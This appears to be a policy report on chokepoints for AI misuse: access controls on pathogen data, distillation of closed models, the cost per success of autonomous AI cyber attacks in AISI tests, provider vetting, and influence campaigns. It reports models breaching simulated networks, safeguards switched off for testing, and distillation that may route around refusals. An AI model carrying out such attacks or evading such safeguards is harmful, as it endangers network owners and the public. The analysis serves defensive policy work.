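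*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) reports that good, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The paper summarises a chapter of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government. Sequ

ences are plentiful, but measurements of how changing a sequence affects a living organism are slower and more expensive to make. Controls on new measurements of this kind are therefore more promising than controls on sequences.

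### Grading biological data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for data about pathogens, with stricter access at each level.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with records of use |
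| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that could make a pandemic virus more dangerous | Screening in advance |

For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a secure environment, where they send their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. A similar system for AI would be expensive because of the computing power it needs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

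The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. An independent board of experts would write the rules, and researchers would be guaranteed decisions by a deadline and could appeal them. The rules would also apply to scientists without government funding, whom the American policy on DNA screening does not cover.

The main objection to data access controls is that open data drives medicine. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a writer at the University of Virginia, notes that scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research in those weeks would have fallen under levels 3 and 4. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic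 Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* describes a more recent example of the risk of relying on gatekeepers. In October 2025, GISAID, a large database of virus sequences, unexpectedly stopped sending regular COVID-19 updates to several services that track how the virus evolves.

Supporters of controls reply that the controls would restrict only a small share of data. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access but opposes anonymous downloads of the riskiest data. Openness already has exceptions. The National Academies report cites federal guidance that lets repositories protect private and sensitive data.

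The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues suggest how small the share could be. Proteins from viruses that infect people made up 0.11% of the entries in their training data, and all viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%. In the second-largest model, removing the smaller set worsened predictions about viral proteins 63% as much as removing the larger one. A narrow rule might therefore achieve most of what a broad one would. The case for level 1 is weaker because it would put routine sequencing of many viruses under managed access, which is hard to call a small exception.

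Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But according to the Virginia post, nobody knew in January 2020 how significant the outbreak was, and an expert panel might not have met. The exemption would work better if it began automatically when a new human disease appeared and lasted until the board ended it. This would expose some sensitive data during false alarms, but that is probably better than delaying a vaccine.

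It is also uncertain which data matters. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need measurements of how viruses behave, but they note that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, restricting the measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision. Jaime Yassif of NTI favours graded access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to human pathogens or must cover more.

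Other policies are making data less scarce. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls for expanding American public databases, which it describes as too scattered for training AI. The two aims are compatible as long as the expansion concentrates on level 0 data, but someone has to grade new data before a repository publishes it.

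Access to new measurements of dangerous viruses could be controlled fairly well, because few laboratories can make the measurements and a repository can record who requests them. Restrictions would be least effective against governments and large companies, which can pay for their own experiments.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is a way to get training data without hiring experts or running experiments. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When the strong model belongs to a competitor, its answers replace work the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

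In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, all Chinese companies, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they say these companies broke the American firms' terms of use and extracted billions of tokens, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it made the companies' models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

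The number of tokens indicates how much the companies copied, but not how much the copying improved their models. Better protection of closed models would make open-weight models fall further behind if distillation is as central as the agencies say, but the effect would be smaller if distillation is only one factor among several.

Safeguards on a closed model might also limit what other models learn from it through distillation, and Kimi K3 provides a little evidence for this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model scored 32.2% on a test of advanced hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, although it was much closer to them on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3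 might have learned general skills from Anthropic's models but little hacking, because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so its models' answers would contain few examples.

The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into training its model to hack. The shortage also didn't hold back other developers for long. By late September, Z.ai's open-weight model had nearly matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. Z.ai either obtained examples despite the restrictions or found another way to train the skill. This may be easier in programming than in biology, because a computer can check whether an attempt at a programming task worked and so produce new training data cheaply.

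A company can look for distillation when questions go through its own service, though heavy legitimate use can look similar. Nobody can watch for it once the stronger model is open-weight, so each strong open release also gives other developers a free source of training data.

Distillation does less to overcome a shortage of biological measurements, because a model's answers can pass on only what it has learned or can infer. Questioning a model cannot produce the result of an experiment that no one has done, although a good prediction may sometimes serve instead. But if a company trained a model on restricted data and let the public use it, the answers could spread some of the information the restriction was meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to take the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data out of the secure environment, and would have someone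 check every result that leaves it. Any public service built on such a model would need similar checks on its answers.

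## Does the cost of running a model limit cyber attacks and other misuse?

Only people who want to build or alter a model need training data, but everyone who uses one needs computing power. Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to do its work. A developer who publishes a model's weights has already paid to train it, but each user still has to pay for inference.

The best evidence on whether the cost of running a model limits misuse comes from tests of cyber attacks. Testers can let a model work alone on a simulated network and record what each attempt cost and how far it got. Similar figures would be much less informative in biology, where much of the work is done by hand in a laboratory.

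### Why a free model can be expensive to use

Moonshot calls its largest open-weight model "3T-class" in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, meaning it has about three trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. To use it, someone must buy a server with many linked processors, rent one by the hour, or pay a hosting company that already runs it.

Hosting companies usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is about three-quarters of an English word. Long tasks use many tokens because the model works in steps and rereads much of the earlier text before each one. Testers have often set a limit of 100 million tokens, equivalent to about 750 long novels, although most of that is repeated text.

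A hosting company can charge little because one copy of the model serves many customers at once. Suppose a suitable server costs $60 an hour and an attempt at a task takes six hours (both figures are invented). Someone who rents the server for a single attempt pays $360. If the server can handle twenty attempts at once and there is enough work to fill it, each costs $18. Running a large model privately is therefore expensive for someone with little work to do, and it is cheaper to use a hosting company, which can see what its customers ask for.

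### Cost per success

The price of one attempt says little by itself, because most attempts may fail. A better measure is the cost per success:

cost per success = cost of one run ÷ chance that the run succeeds

Testers calculate the average cost of a success by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. If a run costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits this measure to Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models.

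An attacker who spends $500 on ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, still has about a 35% chance of failing every time. A 90% chance of at least one success would take 22 attempts and $1,100. Attempts on the same network may not be independent, however. If the model has a 20% chance of success on half of all networks and none on the rest, its average is still 10%, but spending more would not help against the second half.

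Spending more on each attempt raises the chance of success, but with diminishing returns. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

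AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The short runs use an average of 40 million tokens per success. The long runs use somewhat less than 167 million, because a run can stop once it succeeds. The long runs are six times as likely to work, but each success costs up to about four times as much. For a task that short runs never solve, the cost per success is infinite until the token limit is high enough for some runs to succeed. It then falls as the limit increases, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

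Published success rates therefore depend on how much the testers spent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that performance on the institute's simulated networks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A wealthy attacker could do better than the tests indicate.

### What the tests cost

In mid-2026, UK AISI compared the price of a 100-million-token run with different models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both closed models. It cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosting companies may charge more or less.

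V4-Pro's run was the cheapest but not the best value, because it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for hacking. On smaller tasks that both models in a pair could always solve, the open-weight model cost less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The low price per token of open-weight models therefore saves a lot of money, but only on work they can do reliably.

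Even at $85 an attempt, a model might cost less than the human work it replaces. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000. A model that succeeded once in ten attempts would cost $850 per success, and the criminal wouldn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime. For a criminal without such contacts, that may matter more than the saving.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

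In their joint assessment of July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber attack test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven in ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access.

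Its successor did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the newer model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI says no earlier open-weight model had reached this level. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of successful attempts.

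| Simulated network | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Small and weakly defended, access given | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Follows basic security guidance, access given | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| More restricted, starting from outside | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 0 of 10 |
| Well secured, no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Claude Mythos 5: 0 of 12; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

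The first row comes from the July assessment, which had a limit of 100 million tokens, while the newer tests of the two matched models allowed 200 million. Some of the progress between the two Kimi models may reflect the higher token limit, although the later networks were also harder. With only ten attempts each, the differences between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could easily be chance. Zero successes in twelve attempts is also limited evidence that a model can't succeed, since a model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would fail all twelve about one time in twenty.

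Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI found that the model refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it. The model might have scored higher without Moonshot's changes, but it still matched the closed models of June.

Faisal puts the cost of each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 on the second network in the table and $420 on the third, including the failed runs. Failed runs probably cost more, because they can continue until the tokens run out. If they cost twice as much, the figures would be about $240 and $800. No run succeeded on Zero Energy, so a cost per success can't be calculated there.

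A week earlier, AISI had published results showing that a sufficiently capable model can solve the hardest network at low cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A setup error had given the models more internal access than AISI intended, so the results are weaker evidence about breaking in from outside.

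The price fell by 61% from one version to the next. Irregular found a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs became substantially cheaper, even assuming both models cost the same per token. Better models waste fewer tokens on failed ideas, so each success can cost less at the same computing price.

These results show that cost does little to limit a single attack. On every network where a model succeeded, the estimated cost per success was in the hundreds of dollars. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on the hardest network because it lacked the ability, which a later open-weight model may have. Faisal reports that AISI thinks open-weight models will likely match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

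### When the bill is much larger

Original research can cost far more than an attack on one network. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should be unable to forge, and the attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at customer prices, nearly 600 times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy.

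The comparison is unequal, because a successful attack on one network affects only that network. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but a similar weakness in a widely used system could expose everyone who relies on it. If ten thousand organisations used the system, a $100,000 discovery would cost the attacker $10 per organisation, provided that the discovery was still useful by the time the attacker reached each one.

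A bill of $100,000 would stop most individuals, at least for now, but not a government or a successful criminal group. An amateur would also need more than that, because Anthropic's researcher worked with the model and the company could choose a suitable problem. Someone who could not tell which problems were promising might spend that much several times and find nothing.

Most other misuse needs far less computing. At the average token price in UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, 100,000 fraudulent messages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $46. The real price would probably be a few times higher, because writing new text costs more than rereading old text, but still a fraction of a cent per message. A beginner who used ten million tokens of advice during a long laboratory project would pay about $5 at the same rate. Computing costs therefore barely limit fraud or requests for advice, and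 a smaller model on a cheap graphics card may be good enough for fraud.

### One attempt and ten thousand

Total capacity matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of networks at once. The hypothetical server described earlier can run 20 attempts at a time, each lasting six hours, so it completes 80 a day. Ten thousand attempts would occupy one server for 125 days or 125 servers for one day.

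A slow campaign is less dangerous in one respect, because defenders can learn from the first attacks and warn everyone else. An attacker who wants to finish before the warning spreads needs many servers, and has to spend a lot quickly with companies that can see the spending. At $42 an attempt, the full campaign of 10,000 attempts would cost $420,000. If 1% of the attempts succeeded, each network breached would cost $4,200. Whether a criminal would pay this depends on how much a successful intrusion brings in.

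Computing capacity is in short supply for everyone. Mantell and Stewart report an estimate by their Epoch AI colleagues that the number of tokens the world can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. At those rates, demand would grow about two and a half to three times as much as supply in a year, so prices would have to rise or customers would have to wait.

A general shortage that raised prices would do little to protect anyone from a single attack. If prices tripled, the estimated cost per success would rise from $140 to $420. The hypothetical mass campaign would cost $1.26 million instead of $420,000, which would deter some people. But a shortage is a poor safeguard, and encouraging one would be worse, because it also raises costs for defenders who want to search their own systems for flaws, and they have far more systems to cover than an attacker does.

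### Could computing providers check their customers?

Three kinds of company sell access to computing for AI, and they see different things.

| Seller | What the seller can see | What the seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Customer, requests and answers | Refuse requests, vet users, withdraw the model |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | Customer, requests and answers | Refuse requests or close the account |
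| Company renting out servers | Customer, payment and amount of use | Close the account, usually without seeing the work |

OpenAI used the first kind of control when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that the company tightened safeguards on higher-risk cyber work and added checks for people who wanted broader access. Only approved security users can use the more permissive version, and OpenAI still monitors what they do.

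A company that hosts an open-weight model could adopt similar rules, even though the developer has lost control of the weights. It could confirm who its customers are, keep records and look for sustained work against other people's networks. Judging the purpose of that work is harder, because companies pay security professionals to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and much of what those professionals do looks the same as a crime. The network owner's permission makes it legitimate, so a hosting company could ask for proof of that permission before allowing the work to continue, much as a DNA supplier checks that a customer has a legitimate use for an order.

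A company that rents out servers cannot tell from an order for ten hours of computing what the customer will do with it, whereas a DNA supplier can see from an order what the customer wants to make. Many customers rent servers so that nobody else can read their data, and a hospital has good reason to insist on this. Identity checks can help the police find someone after an attack, and they may deter people who do not want to leave a record, but they cannot reliably separate harmful customers from harmless ones beforehand.

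These companies can see how much each customer spends, so a government could require closer checks above some level, say $10,000 a month. This would affect few small firms, and it would cover the hypothetical campaign against ten thousand networks if one company supplied all the computing. It would not cover attackers who needed only a few attempts at $42 each. A threshold low enough to include them would also include an enormous number of students, hobbyists and ordinary businesses.

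Any such rule would also not cover people with their own servers, users of models small enough for a home computer, and customers of companies in countries without the rule. It would also work only if the person who opened the account were the one using it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attackers were relying on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These resellers supply access to a model's API, the connection through which programs use it, to people whom the original company has not approved.

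Computing power therefore doesn't meet several of the criteria for a chokepoint when an attack is small. Attackers have alternatives to rented servers, many companies rent servers out, and few of those companies can see what the servers are used for. Controls are more promising against large campaigns, which need a lot of computing power at once, and at hosting companies that can see users' requests. Basic identity checks are probably worthwhile because they are little trouble for honest customers, but they should not replace protecting the systems that attackers target.

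### What stays scarce when computing is cheap?

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks. Some stages of an attack have traditionally taken so much time or expertise that only well-funded groups could manage them. An expert can take months, for example, to find a previously unknown flaw in software. The researchers argue that the main danger is that AI will make these stages possible with little time, expertise or money.

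A model's effect on the cost of a whole attack is therefore more informative than its score on a security test. If a stage of the attack was already cheap, better performance on it changes the total cost little. The proposed framework would track a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Defenders could then see which stages were getting cheaper and focus on those that attackers still found difficult. They could also judge a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack.

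Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined records of real attacks with experts' estimates of relative cost, which they admit are subjective and depend on the circumstances. The costs also change as soon as attackers adapt, so the data are the weak point of their approach. But the approach does explain why cheap computing does not make every attack easy. An attacker may still lack a weakly defended target, enough time inside a network before someone notices, or a flaw that nobody has fixed.

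#### Weakly defended targets

Ordinary precautions still made a difference in the simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts when it started inside a network that followed basic guidance, one of ten when it started outside a more restricted network, and none of twelve on the well-secured network. These are small numbers from artificial networks, but the changes are all in the expected direction.

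Real incidents also suggest that attackers mostly use AI against familiar weaknesses. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The tools let attackers work faster, more persistently and more cheaply, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise have lacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their aims much.

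Even the strongest models often get into systems through simple weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, in most cases using basic methods.

Many networks are weakly defended today. Until recently, attackers' limited time protected some of the owners, because a criminal with a few skilled colleagues had to choose a small number of promising victims and ignore the rest. If an attempt costs $42 and needs no skilled person, small firms that were not worth attacking before may become worth attacking. Weak targets will become scarce only if their owners improve their defenses, and the owners with the least money and expertise have the most work to do.

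#### Undetected time inside a network

The tests provide the least evidence about this limit. None of AISI's simulated networks had a security team watching for intruders and responding to them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had complained in 2025 that tests of AI often neglected an attacker's ability to stay hidden. AISI says it plans to add active defences.

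The attack on AISI's second network in the table had 23 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and always stopped the attacker when they did, an attacker would get through unnoticed about 31% of the time, and the estimated cost per success for Kimi K3.1 Pro would rise from $140 to about $450. If the chance of noticing each step were 10%, the attacker would get through about 9% of the time, and the cost per success would be about $1,600.

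These sums are still affordable. Detection limits attackers mainly by making retries less likely to succeed. The formula for cost per success assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target as it was, but a defender who notices an intruder can close the route, look for others and warn similar organisations. The attacker's second attempt then has a lower chance of success than the first, and an eleventh may have none.

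However, defenders have to respond quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy took just over five hours. If an organisation checks its alarms only during office hours, an attack that begins on Friday evening could finish long before anyone sees them. Faster models shorten the time an attacker must go undetected, so this limit will weaken unless defenders also respond faster. Automatic systems can isolate a machine within minutes, but the organisation must accept that they will sometimes isolate one that isn't under attack.

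#### Unpatched flaws

A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the target installs the fix. AI has made it quicker to find flaws, and software makers are fixing them at record rates. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. By early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the use of such flaws.

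The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later does not contradict this, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses. Both observations are consistent with AI helping software makers find new flaws faster than it helped criminals use them. That could change as open-weight models improve.

Finding new flaws in real software is still hard, even for the best closed models. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

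A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it tells attackers that the flaw exists. To take invented figures, suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a newly announced flaw and an organisation takes fourteen days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for thirteen days. Installing the fix within two days would reduce that to one. A patching schedule that was adequate two years ago may therefore be too slow now.

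The NCSC drew much the same conclusion after the Zero Energy result. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Connecting fewer systems is the easier step for many of them. Owners have more time to fix a system that outsiders cannot reach, and they may lose nothing by disconnecting it if nobody needed the connection.

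Installing hundreds of fixes within hours is much harder. Each one can break something, so careful organisations test them first, and some hospitals and factories have machines they cannot easily stop. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is surely that a bad decision by a model may shut down a defender's business, but loses an attacker only a few dollars. Software makers could make fixes safer to install automatically. Governments could pay for this work in the free software that many organisations share, where one repair protects many people who could not have made it themselves.

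## Who controls access to audiences, victims and payments?

A model can write a political message or a fraudulent letter for a fraction of a cent, but somebody still has to see it and believe it, and a fraudster also has to get paid and keep the money. These steps limit influence campaigns and fraud differently. An influence campaign, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are, usually has to reach a large audience. A fraudster can make a profit if one person pays, even when a hundred thousand others ignore the letter.

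### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They controlled a supposed research organisation and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the organisation published was these employees' original research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But making fakes with AI was a minority of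 the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The operators' widest success relied on impersonation, an old method. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. The Polish press covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to it. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

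The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and offered them to editors. They also produced batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads.

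| Activity | What it achieved | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign | Press coverage, official denials, a politician's response | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Nearly 100 published or republished by about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

OpenAI had not previously rated any campaign a 5. It has exposed 30 campaigns in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

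The Iranian articles appeared at a rate of fewer than seven a month over about 15 months. A model can write that many in an hour, so the supply of text did not limit the campaign. The operators had to find outlets that would publish unknown writers, and some of these outlets checked very little. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand.

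Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder a few years ago. Editors who used to recognise false authors by their clumsy English now need other checks, such as a video call or a review of the person's earlier work.

OpenAI can study only the campaigns that use its models. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no internal reports to read. Editors and social media companies could still have examined the articles and comments, so they will have to do more of the investigating as campaigns move to downloaded models.

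### Are attention and trust the real shortage?

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that in an earlier group of campaigns, AI increased the volume of content and improved translation but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution. LAist quotes him as saying that people without a credible way to put content in front of an audience are "going to struggle getting it across".

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that three fears about generative AI are overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises some of their reasons. Better quality can conflict with other aims, such as looking authentic. Tailoring has little effect on most recipients because they pay no attention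 to the message. A campaign also needs the means to deliver each version to the right person, which generative AI does not supply.

The argument about quantity has held up well. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking organisation examines. But fact-checkers choose what to examine, so the figure does not show how many of these falsehoods the public sees or believes. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some campaigns rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement.

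The argument about quality is weaker now. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about 2023 models, and the Iranian articles suggest that good prose can help a campaign get past an editor.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but a small one would be hard to detect and could still matter in a close election.

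Trust is harder to measure than attention. The Peruvian story spread in Poland because it confirmed a grievance many Poles already had against Ukrainian nationalists. People need little proof to believe a false story that fits what they already suspect, but even a polished one may persuade nobody if it doesn't fit. Improving the model does not change the grievance or people's trust in the institutions that might correct the story.

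### Could convincing personas change this?

The main reply is that AI can now run accounts as well as write posts. These accounts can hold conversations, remember what people said and support one another. Jon Roozenbeek of the University of Cambridge says that a sophisticated bot can run a campaign through hundreds of fake accounts, and that such accounts are becoming more persuasive and harder to spot. Researchers have already found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI for automated conversations.

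Such accounts could ease both shortages. A stranger who ignores a public comment may answer a personal message, and weeks of friendly conversation can build trust. Hundreds of accounts that seem independent can make a rare opinion look common. Campaigns used to need many employees to do this.

Whether a persuasion campaign works depends on how many people take part as well as on how persuasive the conversation is. In an invented example, a campaign shows comments to a million people, 2% read them, and 0.5% of those readers change their minds, so it persuades 100 people. A second campaign uses personal conversations, which are ten times as persuasive and change the minds of 5% of those who take part. It persuades 50 people if only 0.1% of a million are willing to talk, and 500 if 1% are.

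An experiment that pays volunteers to talk to a chatbot can measure the 5%, but not how many strangers would answer one. Actual campaigns have had modest results so far. The Iranian comments of 2025 and 2026, some in Persian and others in English, drew little response. But likes and replies are a poor measure of private conversations, and researchers cannot count fake personas that nobody has detected. Platforms could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving independent researchers data on how often people answer accounts later found to be fake, and how long they keep talking.

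The largest influence campaigns still seem to need many people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports on an effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent, which OpenAI described as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". A model that manages hundreds of personas would make a much bigger difference to a small group than to a state, which can already hire the people it needs.

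### What does a fake account cost?

Personas need accounts, and most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number. Some businesses, often based in countries with little legal oversight, sell these verifications in bulk. Some of them operate SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

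| Country | Average price of one verification | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

A verification in Japan costs nearly fifty times as much as one in Britain. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Policy can therefore have a large effect on the price, but a government that wanted a thousand accounts could afford them even in Japan.

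Expensive registration and fast removal of fake accounts work much better together than either does alone. Suppose a campaign wants to keep a thousand accounts running for a year. If each account survives the year, the verifications cost $100 at the British price and $4,930 at the Japanese one. If each survives only a week, the campaign needs 52,000 verifications, which cost $5,200 and about $256,000 respectively. Each replacement also starts without followers or a history.

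Platforms also affect the price by rejecting suspicious registrations. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the same price per attempt, a working account from the first vendor would cost more than four times as much.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verifications cost an average of 12% more for Telegram and 15% more for WhatsApp. Users of these services can see an account's phone number, so a campaign needs local numbers to look local. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about an election in another. The increases suggest that somebody was buying accounts to influence voters, but they are not evidence of who was buying or whether any voter was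 persuaded.

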